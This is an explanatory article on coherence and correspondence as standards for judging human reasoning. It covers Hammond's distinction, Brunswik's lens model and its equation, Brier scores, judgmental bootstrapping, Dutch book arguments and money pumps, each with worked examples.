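# Coherence and correspondence as standards of good reasoning

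## What it means to judge reasoning by consistency or by accuracy

Coherence and correspondence are two standards for judging how well a person reasons. Coherence requires a person's beliefs or preferences to be consistent with one another under the rules of logic, probability or choice. Correspondence requires their judgments to match the facts, or their behaviour to succeed in their environment. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond introduced the terms to research on judgment and decision making and used them to classify rival research traditions.

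The two standards can rank the same people in opposite orders. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give an example about the cause of AIDS. One person is 99% confident that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% confident that it does. The figures add up to 100%, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial must, so these beliefs are coherent, but they are badly wrong. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and did not introduce a timely treatment programme, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. A second person is 99.9% confident that HIV causes AIDS and 1% confident that it does not. Those figures add up to 100.9%, which is incoherent, yet this person is almost exactly right and would have backed the treatment.

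In this example, the second person's incoherence is less than one percentage point, while the first person's error is close to the largest possible. The example shows that the two standards can disagree, but not how often they do.

### The main rules of coherence

Arkes and colleagues list about a dozen coherence rules that psychologists have treated as tests of rationality, from the laws of deductive logic to consistency in choices over time. Among the most familiar are two about credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) and two about preferences.

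If exactly one of several events must happen, the probabilities a person assigns to them should sum to 1. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, gives the example of someone who breaks this rule by putting the probability that X will win a competition at 0.6 and the probability that Y will win it at 0.7. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, 91.9% of the intelligence analysts tested gave likelihoods that did not sum to 1, and for 67.7% the total was too high.

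A conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. The best-known violation of this rule comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), which describes a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken, and a former philosophy student with a deep concern for social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had a new group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives people less reason to read it that way, and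 82% still rated the conjunction higher.

Preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to London should also prefer Rome to London. If they prefer London to Rome instead, their preferences form a circle, and in theory a trader could keep charging them a small fee to swap each destination for one they prefer.

People should make the same choice when the same options are described in different words. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) with a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% of respondents chose the certain option. "400 people will die" describes the same outcome as "200 people will be saved",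 but most respondents preferred the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths.

A researcher can apply all four rules without knowing any facts about the matter being judged. Linda does not exist, for example, so nobody could check whether a judgment about her job was accurate. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes Hammond's observation that, in coherence research generally, a test of empirical accuracy may be unavailable "in principle or fact". However, as Tversky and Kahneman noted, probability theory only constrains the relations among the probabilities of uncertain events and does not determine the probabilities themselves. A credence of 0.99 that HIV is harmless satisfies those constraints as long as the credence in its denial is 0.01.

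### Measures of correspondence

For questions with a known answer, such as the population of a city, correspondence is how close the judgment is to the right answer. Probabilities are harder to score, because a forecast of a 70% chance of rain may have been a good one even if the day stays dry.

One way to judge the accuracy of probability forecasts is to pool many of them and compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

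The Brier score reflects differences in accuracy that calibration misses. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The forecaster who always says 30% has a gap of 0.7 on the 30% of days when it rains and 0.3 on the rest, so the score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A second forecaster who says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01. The second forecaster is far more accurate but less well calibrated, because it rains every time the forecast is 90%, rather than nine times in ten.

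The same arithmetic applies to the two people with views on HIV. "HIV causes AIDS" counts as 1 and its denial as 0.

| | Credence that HIV causes AIDS | Credence that it does not | Squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person (coherent) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9801 and 0.9801 | 0.9801 |
| Second person (incoherent) | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.000001 and 0.0001 | about 0.00005 |

Some authors add the squared gaps instead of averaging them, which makes no difference to the ranking when everyone answers the same questions.

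Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives a forecaster reason to report her real credence. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through the case of a forecaster whose real credence in an event is 0.6. If she announces 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she announces 0.65, her expected penalty rises to 0.2425. A score on which a forecaster expects to do best by stating exactly what she believes is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap is not a proper scoring rule, because with it she expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.6, 0.47 for announcing 0.65, and 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

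Arkes and colleagues use "correspondence" more widely than this. Their measures include health, wealth, school performance, marital happiness and, ultimately, how well an organism survives and reproduces. These are measures of successful action rather than accurate belief. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, traces the confusion caused by using one word for both. Hammond meant the match between a judgment and the fact it is about, but later researchers stretched the term to cover speed, economy of effort, reproductive fitness and successful dealings with other people.

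Accuracy and success often go together, but either can occur without the other. Someone who overestimates the chance of rain will carry an umbrella more often than the forecast warrants, and may stay drier than a neighbour with more accurate beliefs. Accuracy also takes time and effort, and Baron points out that a person who works through an elaborate calculation before deciding may lose more from the delay than the better answer is worth. Baron finds correspondence hard to apply to decisions because, while a belief can be true or false, the right decision usually depends on what the decision maker values. A choice could still be judged by its success, provided someone can say what counts as success.

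### Reliability is something else

In everyday speech, a "consistent" judge gives the same answer to the same question on different occasions. This is reliability, which differs from coherence, or how well answers to different questions fit together. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call coherence and correspondence "gold standards" in *How generalizable is good judgment?* They treat giving similar answers to similar cases as a "silver standard" to use when the gold standards are unavailable.

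In a 1998 experiment, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for a repeated case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time. These figures measure the doctors' reliability but not their coherence. A doctor who gives a probability of 0.7 to heart failure and 0.5 to its absence, and repeats both numbers a week later, is reliable but incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A doctor who gives 0.7 and 0.3 at first, then 0.4 and 0.6 for the same file a week later, is coherent each time but unreliable.

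### The link with theories of truth

The terms "coherence" and "correspondence" come from two philosophical theories of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that, on the coherence theory, a proposition is true because it fits with a particular set of other propositions, generally ones that people believe. On the correspondence theory, a proposition is true because of objective features of the world. Bertrand Russell raised a classic objection to the coherence theory, which is that a false proposition can still cohere with some set of propositions. The encyclopedia's example is "Jane Austen was hanged for murder". Coherence theorists reply that only sets people believe count, and nobody believes the set that this sentence fits.

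A psychologist can test people for coherence without taking a side in this dispute, because using the test to evaluate reasoners doesn't require believing that coherence makes beliefs true. Someone who holds that truth is correspondence to fact can still treat coherence as a useful but fallible sign of it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested that coherence could be used this way, and Donald Davidson argued that a belief's coherence with other beliefs is a good indication that it matches the facts. Using a Brier score doesn't require accepting the correspondence theory either. The score is computed from a 1 or a 0 for whether each event happened, and people who disagree about what truth is can still agree that it rained on Tuesday.

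Philosophers also have a coherence theory of justification, on which a belief is reasonable to hold because it fits with other beliefs. Some of them take coherence to mean that beliefs explain and support one another, which is much more than the probability rules require. Two credences about unrelated matters, such as tomorrow's weather and the date of a battle, can satisfy those rules without supporting each other. In *Coherence*, Worsnip complains of the "bewildering variety" of uses of the term.

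### Perfect accuracy requires coherence, but not the reverse

Perfectly accurate credences are 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes them as the credences of an omniscient being. They always obey the rules of probability. For example, when exactly one of several events must happen, the one that happens gets a 1 and the rest get 0, so the total is 1. A conjunction is true only when both its parts are, so it never gets a 1 while one of its parts gets a 0.

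Predd and colleagues credit the mathematician Bruno de Finetti with the general result that a set of credences is coherent if and only if it is a weighted average of the logically possible combinations of truth values, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. For the pair "Linda is a feminist bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller", the possible combinations are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), while (1, 0) is impossible. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 are coherent because they are the average of the three possible combinations with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Credences of 0.95 and 0.55 are incoherent because the first number is never larger than the second in any of the possible combinations, so it can't be larger in a weighted average of them. Perfectly accurate credences are always coherent because the truth is always one of the possible combinations. But every other weighted average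 is also coherent, however far it is from the truth, which is how the first person in the HIV example can be coherent and score 0.98.

This asymmetry is of little use for judging ordinary reasoners, who are never perfectly accurate, whether or not they are coherent. Predd and colleagues also prove the stronger result that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty however the facts turn out. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) recounts that de Finetti had earlier defined coherence in two ways. He called credences coherent if no other set has a lower Brier score however the facts turn out, or alternatively if no set of bets at the person's own odds guarantees a loss.

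Perfect calibration, unlike perfect accuracy, does not guarantee coherence. Suppose a forecaster covers twenty tennis matches. In ten of them she gives each player a 60% chance of winning, and in the other ten she gives one player 60% and the opponent 20%. Her probabilities are incoherent for every match because they don't add up to 100%. But if the players she gave 60% in the second group win eight of their ten matches, she is perfectly calibrated, since 18 of her 30 forecasts of 60% and two of her ten forecasts of 20% come true.

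## Hammond's distinction and Brunswik's lens model

Hammond introduced the two standards to explain why psychologists disagreed about how well people reason. In works published in 1990, 1996 and 2007, he argued that their conclusions depend on the standard they use. Researchers who check people's answers against logic and probability theory tend to find people irrational, while those who check people's judgments against the facts often find people competent.

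Hammond's main example of coherence research was the "heuristics and biases" programme, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s and which produced the Linda problem. His main example of correspondence research was the work of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception who had taught him. In a passage that Dunwoody quotes, Hammond observed that correspondence researchers rarely ask whether an accurate judgment came from a rational process. Coherence researchers examine whether the process was rational, regardless of the judgment's accuracy.

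Research on base rates, which measure how common something is in a population, illustrates the disagreement. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions of individuals from a group of engineers and lawyers, and asked how probable it was that each was an engineer. They told some participants that 30% of the group were engineers, and others that 70% were. Suppose a description fits four times as large a share of the engineers as of the lawyers. Bayes's theorem, the rule for combining a base rate with other evidence, then gives a probability of 63% in the first case and 90% in the second. The participants' answers hardly depended on which base rate they had heard. Kahneman and Tversky could identify this as an error without knowing anyone's actual job.

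People look more capable when they learn base rates from experience. In a 2005 experiment, participants repeatedly predicted which of two events would happen and earned a point for each correct prediction. They could rely on the base rate or on a cue. After 200 trials with feedback, participants who had seen a stable base rate followed it 56% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had seen it fluctuate. In a further experiment, one of the two sources gave 10% more correct predictions than the other. Participants followed the base rate 69% of the time when it was the better source and 26% when it was the worse one. The same training did not improve their answers to word problems like those Kahneman and Tversky used.

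This contrast fits Hammond's claim but doesn't prove it, because the task changed along with the standard, from reading a puzzle to learning over hundreds of trials. A cleaner test is to score the same people's answers to the same questions by both standards. Two other researchers did this with experts' estimates of the risks of sexually transmitted infections, and the experts did well on accuracy but badly on coherence.

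### Why Hammond wanted both standards

Hammond asked psychologists to accept coherence and correspondence equally as standards, and he thought public policy in particular needed both. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe his 1996 book on social policy as guardedly optimistic that policy makers can balance the two.

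Hammond based his argument on how decisions go wrong. A university that must accept or reject each applicant will accept some who fail and reject some who would have succeeded. As long as it can't predict perfectly, a stricter threshold reduces the first kind of error only by adding to the second. Hammond also drew on Brunswik's finding that intuition and analysis produce different patterns of error. Intuitive judgments were seldom exactly right but seldom far off, while analytical ones were often exactly right but occasionally very wrong. A calculation can be consistent at every step and still give a disastrous answer if one of the starting figures is wrong, so someone needs to compare the result with the facts. But the results of a policy may take years to appear, and until then its designers can at least check that their assumptions and aims are consistent.

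An earlier case shows how the work might be divided. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point bullets, which they said would better stop a suspect from shooting back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets, so politicians were judging ballistics and the experts were judging policy.

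Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman separated the two questions. They first established that the policy makers cared about stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three dimensions. Hammond and Adelman weighted the dimensions equally and found a bullet that stopped people better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury. The police and the city council adopted it. The experts' ratings were factual claims, which could be right or wrong. The equal weights were a value judgment, but applying them to every bullet kept the choice consistent with the stated values. The recommendation was based on the experts' predictions rather than on injury counts from before and after the change.

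In some settings, people can be accurate by checking for coherence. Dunwoody summarises an argument by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier that engineers have designed modern cockpits to work this way. Pilots once judged height and distance largely by looking out of the window, but now they mostly need to check that the instrument readings fit together. This works only if the instruments are accurate.

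### How the lens model works

Brunswik's lens model is a framework for studying how people judge something they can't observe directly. Brunswik developed it to study perception, and in 1955 Hammond was the first to apply it to another subject, the judgments of clinical psychologists.

The lens model describes how a person judges a fact they cannot observe directly, such as a patient's intelligence or tomorrow's temperature. The judge relies on cues, none of which is fully reliable, and gives each some weight in forming a judgment. Each cue's real relationship with the fact may be stronger or weaker than the judge supposes. The more closely the judge's weights match these real relationships, the more accurate the judgments tend to be. The name comes from the usual diagram, in which lines spread out from the fact to the cues and converge on the judgment, like light passing through a lens.

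In one of the studies in Hammond's 1955 paper, ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and a researcher compared the judgments with the patients' scores on an IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The median rose to 0.64 when the clinicians also had a record of what the patients had said. The four most informative cues, combined with the best possible weights, had a correlation of 0.479 with IQ. Some clinicians relied on cues that were unrelated to IQ, and others neglected useful ones.

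### The lens model equation

In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues published an equation that divides a judge's accuracy into parts. To use it, a researcher needs a set of cases with the cues, the judgments and the true values. The researcher fits two linear regressions, one that predicts the true values from the cues and one that predicts the judgments from the same cues. In the simplified form that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker gave it, the equation is:

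rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the true values.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the true values and the first regression's predictions of them.
- Rₛ is the judge's "cognitive control", the correlation between the judgments and the second regression's predictions of them. It is high when the judge applies the same weights from case to case.
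- G is linear knowledge, the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues in much the same way as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between the two regressions' errors. It is above 0 when the judge picks up something real that the linear models miss, such as a cue that the researcher left out or a pattern that is not a weighted sum.

The equation is a mathematical identity, not a theory of how people think. Regressing the true values and the judgments on the same cues splits each into a prediction and an error, and the errors are uncorrelated with either set of predictions. The judgments and the true values can therefore be correlated only through their predictions, which give the first term, or through their errors, which give the second.

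A judge with Rₑ and Rₛ of 0.8, G of 0.9 and C of 0 has an achievement of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. The table shows how achievement changes if the judge improves in different ways.

| | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.576 |
| With perfect linear knowledge | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.640 |
| With perfect control | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.720 |
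| With both | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Original judge with some non-linear knowledge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.648 |

This judge would gain more from applying their current weights consistently than from learning the right ones. Even with perfect knowledge and control, their achievement would reach only 0.8, because the cues don't fully determine the facts.

Hammond's team first used the equation to reanalyse a 1963 study in which clinicians at three levels of sophistication predicted patients' IQ scores from ten Rorschach cues. The study's original conclusion was that experience made no difference. Hammond's team found that Rₛ and C were similar across the groups, but G was higher in the more sophisticated ones. Clinicians in those groups had learned something about the cues from their training that did not show up when only overall accuracy was compared.

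### Consistency as a limit on accuracy

When C is 0, achievement cannot exceed Rₛ, however much the judge knows. Strictly, Rₑ and Rₛ are upper limits on achievement only when C is 0, though Dhami and Mumpower describe them as limits in general. A judge who picks up enough of what the linear models miss can exceed both. In practice C is usually small, so the limits roughly hold.

A form of internal consistency therefore affects accuracy, but it is closer to reliability than to coherence. Hammond and his colleagues later distinguished cognitive control (Rₛ) from the narrower consistency of judging identical cases similarly when they come up again. That narrower consistency limits Rₛ. If a judge's first and second judgments of the same cases have a correlation of 0.64, and the variation is random, Rₛ can be at most 0.8, the square root of 0.64. It can be lower, because a weighted sum of the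 cues may not exactly reproduce even a rule the judge applies without fail. For example, a doctor may worry about a symptom only in patients over 60, and no weighted sum of symptom and age matches that rule exactly.

Neither measure tests whether a judge's answers to different questions obey the rules of probability. A doctor whose probabilities for heart failure and for its absence add up to 1.2 for every patient can still have a perfect Rₛ of 1 for both sets of judgments.

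Achievement also measures only part of correspondence. A clinician who overestimates every patient's IQ by exactly 20 points has an achievement of 1, the same as one who gets every score right, because adding a constant to a set of numbers doesn't change its correlation with another set. The Brier score would penalise the equivalent error in a probability forecast.

### How accurate people are in lens model studies

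Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined the results of 78 papers from five decades, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Average achievement was 0.55, and the components averaged 0.81 for G, 0.80 for Rₛ, 0.79 for Rₑ and 0.05 for C. The final version (2008) covers 249 tasks, and Dhami and Mumpower give its average achievement as 0.56.

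Karelaia and Hogarth call this level of achievement fairly high, but whether it makes people competent depends on what one expects of them. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common, which is about 31% for a correlation of 0.56. The best linear combination of the cues would account for about 62%.

The average also depends on practice. In 186 of the 259 tasks, participants could learn over repeated blocks of trials, and Karelaia and Hogarth used the results from the last block. Achievement averaged 0.60 in those tasks and 0.44 in the rest. In a smaller meta-analysis of 43 tasks, the average was 0.42, with a range from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions.

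Across tasks, achievement varied more closely with characteristics of the judges than with the predictability of the task. It correlated 0.77 with knowledge (G), 0.52 with consistency (Rₛ) and 0.40 with task predictability (Rₑ). G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. After allowing for differences between the tasks, experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate.

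The psychologist Berndt Brehmer had found that people become less consistent when a task is less predictable. He suggested that they keep revising their approach but can't tell from noisy results whether the revisions help. Karelaia and Hogarth found this pattern in field studies, where Rₑ and Rₛ correlated at 0.52, but not in laboratory studies. They also found no evidence that people improved from learning the right answer after each judgment, though information about how the cues related to the facts did help.

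These averages may not describe judgment in everyday life. Brunswik wanted psychologists to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, so that experimental tasks resemble the ones they want to generalise to. Few researchers have followed this approach, which he called representative design, and Hammond admitted that he had not always done so himself. Real cues are usually correlated, as a patient's symptoms are, but in 62% of the laboratory tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth classified, the cues were uncorrelated. In all the field studies, the cues were correlated to some degree.

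### Replacing judges with models of themselves

If inconsistency makes judges less accurate, a model that copies a judge's weights and applies them without random variation might do better than the judge. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. A researcher fits a regression that predicts a judge's past judgments from the cues, then uses the regression's predictions in place of new judgments. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answers, but the model keeps any mistakes in the judge's weights.

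The model's achievement is G × Rₑ. For the judge in the worked example this is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.576 for the judge. The model also loses any non-linear knowledge the judge has, so it may not outperform the judge. Here the judge would do better than the model only if C were above 0.4. If Rₛ were 0.95, the model would have less inconsistency to remove, and a C of about 0.2 would be enough.

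Across the tasks in Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, average achievement was 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the judges. The models' figure may be too high. Karelaia and Hogarth note that a model should be tested on cases that the researcher did not use to build it, whereas the equation uses the same cases for building and testing.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found a smaller advantage. They excluded studies in which judges received feedback, because people seldom get it in real life, and analyzed the remaining 35 studies, which covered 52 tasks. The models' average advantage was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. It was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the interval for experts included zero. They report that the models did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, but only 35 of the gains in their list of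 results are large enough to show at two decimal places.

The results varied widely by task. Models of students who estimated runners' marathon times beat the students by 0.16 to 0.24. Models of weather forecasters who predicted temperature and rainfall did no better than the forecasters. Models of the clinicians in the 1963 IQ study did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 to 0.19. Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and other flaws in the data, which raised the average advantage to 0.23. This is an estimate of what perfect data would have shown.

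Bootstrapping is fairly good evidence that more consistency can improve accuracy, at least for novices. But the model removes a judge's unreliability without making the judge's beliefs about different questions agree with one another.

### Criticisms of the distinction

Many psychologists adopted Hammond's terms but did not all mean the same thing by them. Polonioli shows that the meaning of "coherence" changed, though less than that of "correspondence". Hammond defined coherence as consistency among the elements of a person's judgment. Later authors defined it as agreement between a judgment and a formal model such as Bayes's theorem. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who built on Brunswik's work, also counted a willingness to make trade-offs as part of coherence. But a person can refuse to make trade-offs and still have consistent preferences, as when someone always buys the safest car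 and looks at the price only to break ties.

Coherence can also mean that a finding fits into a wider theory. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis worked at a Vienna maternity hospital where about 9.9% of mothers died on the ward used to train medical students, compared with 3.3% on the ward for midwives. The students went to the ward straight from autopsies. Semmelweis introduced handwashing with chlorinated lime, and deaths from childbed fever fell to just over 1%. His beliefs about handwashing broke no rule of logic or probability, but other doctors rejected the result, and the hospital dropped the practice after he left. Dawson and Gregory (2009), in *Correspondence and coherence in science*, suggest that one reason was the lack of a coherent explanation, since the germ theory of disease was not yet established.

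Polonioli recommends dropping the terms "coherence" and "correspondence" and instead contrasting rule-based rationality (following norms such as the probability axioms) with goal-based rationality (achieving one's goals). This contrast describes many current disputes better than Hammond's terms do. But it again puts accurate belief and successful action under one heading, though a person can have either without the other. It also makes accuracy matter only to someone who has it as a goal, but a forecast can be right or wrong whatever the forecaster wanted. Polonioli accepts that the notion of a goal needs more work, especially if it is to apply to animals.

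Dunwoody would keep Hammond's two standards but argues that psychologists need a third, which is whether people achieve their goals. Hammond took his standards from theories of truth, and Dunwoody bases the third on another major theory of truth, pragmatism. Pragmatists, such as the American philosopher William James, tie the truth of a belief to how useful it is to hold. As a theory of truth, pragmatism faces the old objection that some useful beliefs are false, but psychologists can use the third standard, like the other two, without accepting the theory behind it.

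Dunwoody also distinguishes consistency within one person's beliefs from consistency with norms that other people accept, such as Bayes's theorem. The difference matters when someone has never heard of the norm. But the two often overlap, because a person who violates a rule of probability usually holds degrees of belief that conflict with one another, whether or not they know the rule.

Hammond's distinction classifies measures better than it classifies schools of research. A researcher scores an answer for coherence by checking it against the person's other answers, using a rule that connects them, and for accuracy by comparing it with the fact. Scoring an action for success requires knowing the goal and the outcome. Both of Hammond's camps have used the kind of measure he associated with the other. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition studied calibration, which is a test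 of correspondence, and often found people overconfident. Lens model researchers have also found poor performance. In a 1972 study, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and Karelaia and Hogarth call their performance "abysmal" when measured against how long the patients lived.

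## The case for coherence as the standard

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage developed the theory that made coherence a standard of rationality, and Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people's judgments met it. Defenders of this standard can agree that accurate beliefs are better than inaccurate ones, but they doubt that results are a good way to judge the reasoning behind a belief or choice, because results depend partly on luck and often arrive late or not at all.

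### Luck and missing answers

It seems fairer to judge a decision by what the person knew when they made it than by its result. Suppose someone pays $1 for a ticket that pays $10 unless a fair die lands on six, and it lands on six. Buying the ticket was still a good decision. A friend who turned down the same ticket made a bad decision but ended up a dollar better off, so judging by results would wrongly rank the friend's decision higher.

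Luck affects forecasts too. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day, whatever happened the day before. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 50%. The forecaster who says 50% gets the better Brier score about 15% of the time over ten days, but only about 1% of the time over a hundred days. So although luck is a strong reason not to judge people by the outcome of a single decision, such as whether to have an operation, it is a weak reason to ignore years of weather forecasts.

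The argument from luck also supports a broader standard than coherence. Someone who has watched the die land fairly thousands of times, but gives a six a probability of 95% and the other numbers 5% combined, is coherent. They would still be wrong to refuse the ticket, because what they knew should have led them to different credences.

A second advantage of coherence is that people can check it before the outcome is known. Suppose a planner gives a 20% chance that the sea at a port will rise by a metre before 2100, and a 15% chance that it will do so before 2150. A colleague can point out the mistake today, since any rise before 2100 is also a rise before 2150. The check doesn't show which figure to change, and both may be far too low.

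These are reasons to find coherence useful, but they don't explain why incoherence is a fault. Defenders of coherence have offered two kinds of explanation, one based on bad choices and the other on inaccurate beliefs.

### Dutch books

Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage argued that people with incoherent credences are disposed to make self-defeating choices, as Joyce recounts in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). De Finetti's version starts by linking credences to bets. A person has a credence of 0.6 in a claim if they regard 60 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The stakes should be small so that the person's attitude to large losses doesn't affect the price.

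Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. They regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket on each, so a bookmaker sells them both tickets.

| | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for $0.60 | gains $0.40 | loses $0.60 |
| Ticket on not-A, bought for $0.60 | loses $0.60 | gains $0.40 |
| Total | loses $0.20 | loses $0.20 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, where each bet is fair by the person's own credences but the set is certain to lose them money. If the two credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek gives the example of Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. Joshua would sell both tickets for a total of 40 cents and then have to pay out $1.

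The same method works for the other rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.95 that Linda is a feminist bank teller and 0.55 that she is a bank teller would buy a ticket on the first claim for 95 cents and sell one on the second for 55 cents, leaving them 40 cents down. If the ticket they bought pays out, so does the one they sold, so they can never win the 40 cents back.

No bookmaker can guarantee a loss for someone with coherent credences. Every ticket is worth exactly its price by that person's own probabilities, so any combination of trades has an expected gain of zero. No combination can therefore lose money in every possible outcome, because its expected gain would then be negative.

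The standard objection is that a person can decline the bets. Few people meet a bookmaker who knows their credences. Some defenders of the argument reply that the loss is only a symptom of inconsistency. Exactly one of the two tickets in the table will pay out, so together they are worth $1, but the person values them at 60 cents each. They have put two different values on the same thing, whether or not they bet. Joyce attributes arguments of this kind to Howson and Urbach and to Christensen.

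This reply assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. De Finetti's theory requires anyone who finds each of several bets fair to find the combination fair too. A person who would pay 60 cents for either ticket but refuse to pay $1.20 for both rejects the assumption. Joyce considers a similar shortcut, requiring outright that a person's estimates add up, and expects it to persuade few people who doubt that credences should add up. The Dutch book argument is more convincing as a way to show that someone's valuations conflict than as a prediction that they will lose money.

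### Money pumps

The corresponding argument about preferences is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 whose dean offers them a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic cares more about rank when the salaries differ by $500, and more about pay when they differ by $1,000. They therefore prefer full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

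The candidate pays the dean $20 to switch from the full professorship to the assistant one, another $20 to switch to the associate post, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship. They now have the offer they started with and $60 less. The argument assumes only that someone who prefers one thing to another will pay some amount, however small, to get it.

As with Dutch books, the candidate could decline to trade. If they know which trades are coming, they can work backwards from the last one, where they would pay to swap the associate post for the full professorship. Accepting the associate post would therefore leave them with the full professorship and less money, and they would rather keep the assistant post. So they make the first trade and refuse the second, having paid for a post they prefer to the original offer. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money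 pump.

Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers, and to have the candidate know the whole schedule in advance:

1. The candidate can pay $20 to keep the full professorship, which ends the negotiation.
2. If they refuse, the dean offers the associate post in exchange for the full professorship.
3. If they refuse that too, the dean offers the assistant post instead.

At the third step, the candidate would take the assistant post, which they prefer to the full professorship. The second step is therefore a choice between the associate post and the assistant post, and they would take the associate post. That makes the first step a choice between the full professorship for $20 and the associate post. If they prefer the full professorship even at that price, they pay. They could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers, but they pay because they look ahead to the later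 choices.

The candidate could also escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the assumption that rules this out. Gustafsson holds that a choice should depend only on what the person can still get, and not on offers they have already turned down. Someone who rejects this assumption can keep the professorship for free, but they must refuse the assistant post at the third step, although they prefer it to the job they have. The plan protects them only because they stop acting on one of their three preferences, which is a large concession to the view that a person shouldn't hold all three together.

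Gustafsson uses similar arguments against preferences that look much more sensible than circular ones. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because both carry that risk anyway. The second pair is the first pair with an added one-in-three chance of nothing. This combination of preferences violates independence, the rule in expected utility theory that mixing the same extra chance into two options should not reverse a preference between them.

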